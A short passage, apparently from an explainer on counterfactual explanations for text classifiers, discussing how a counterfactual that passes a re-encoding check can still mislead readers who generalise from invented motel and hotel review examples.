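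A counterfactual text that has passed the re-encoding check can't be wrong in this way, because the check has already shown that the classifier's label changes. It can still mislead a reader who generalises from it. In the invented example, the reader might next have to predict the classifier's label for "Clean motel with a lovely garden". A reader who has seen "Great motel, and the staff were kind" would probably predict "negative" and be right. A reader who has seen only "Awful hotel, and the staff were rude" would predict "positive", as she would have with no explanation.
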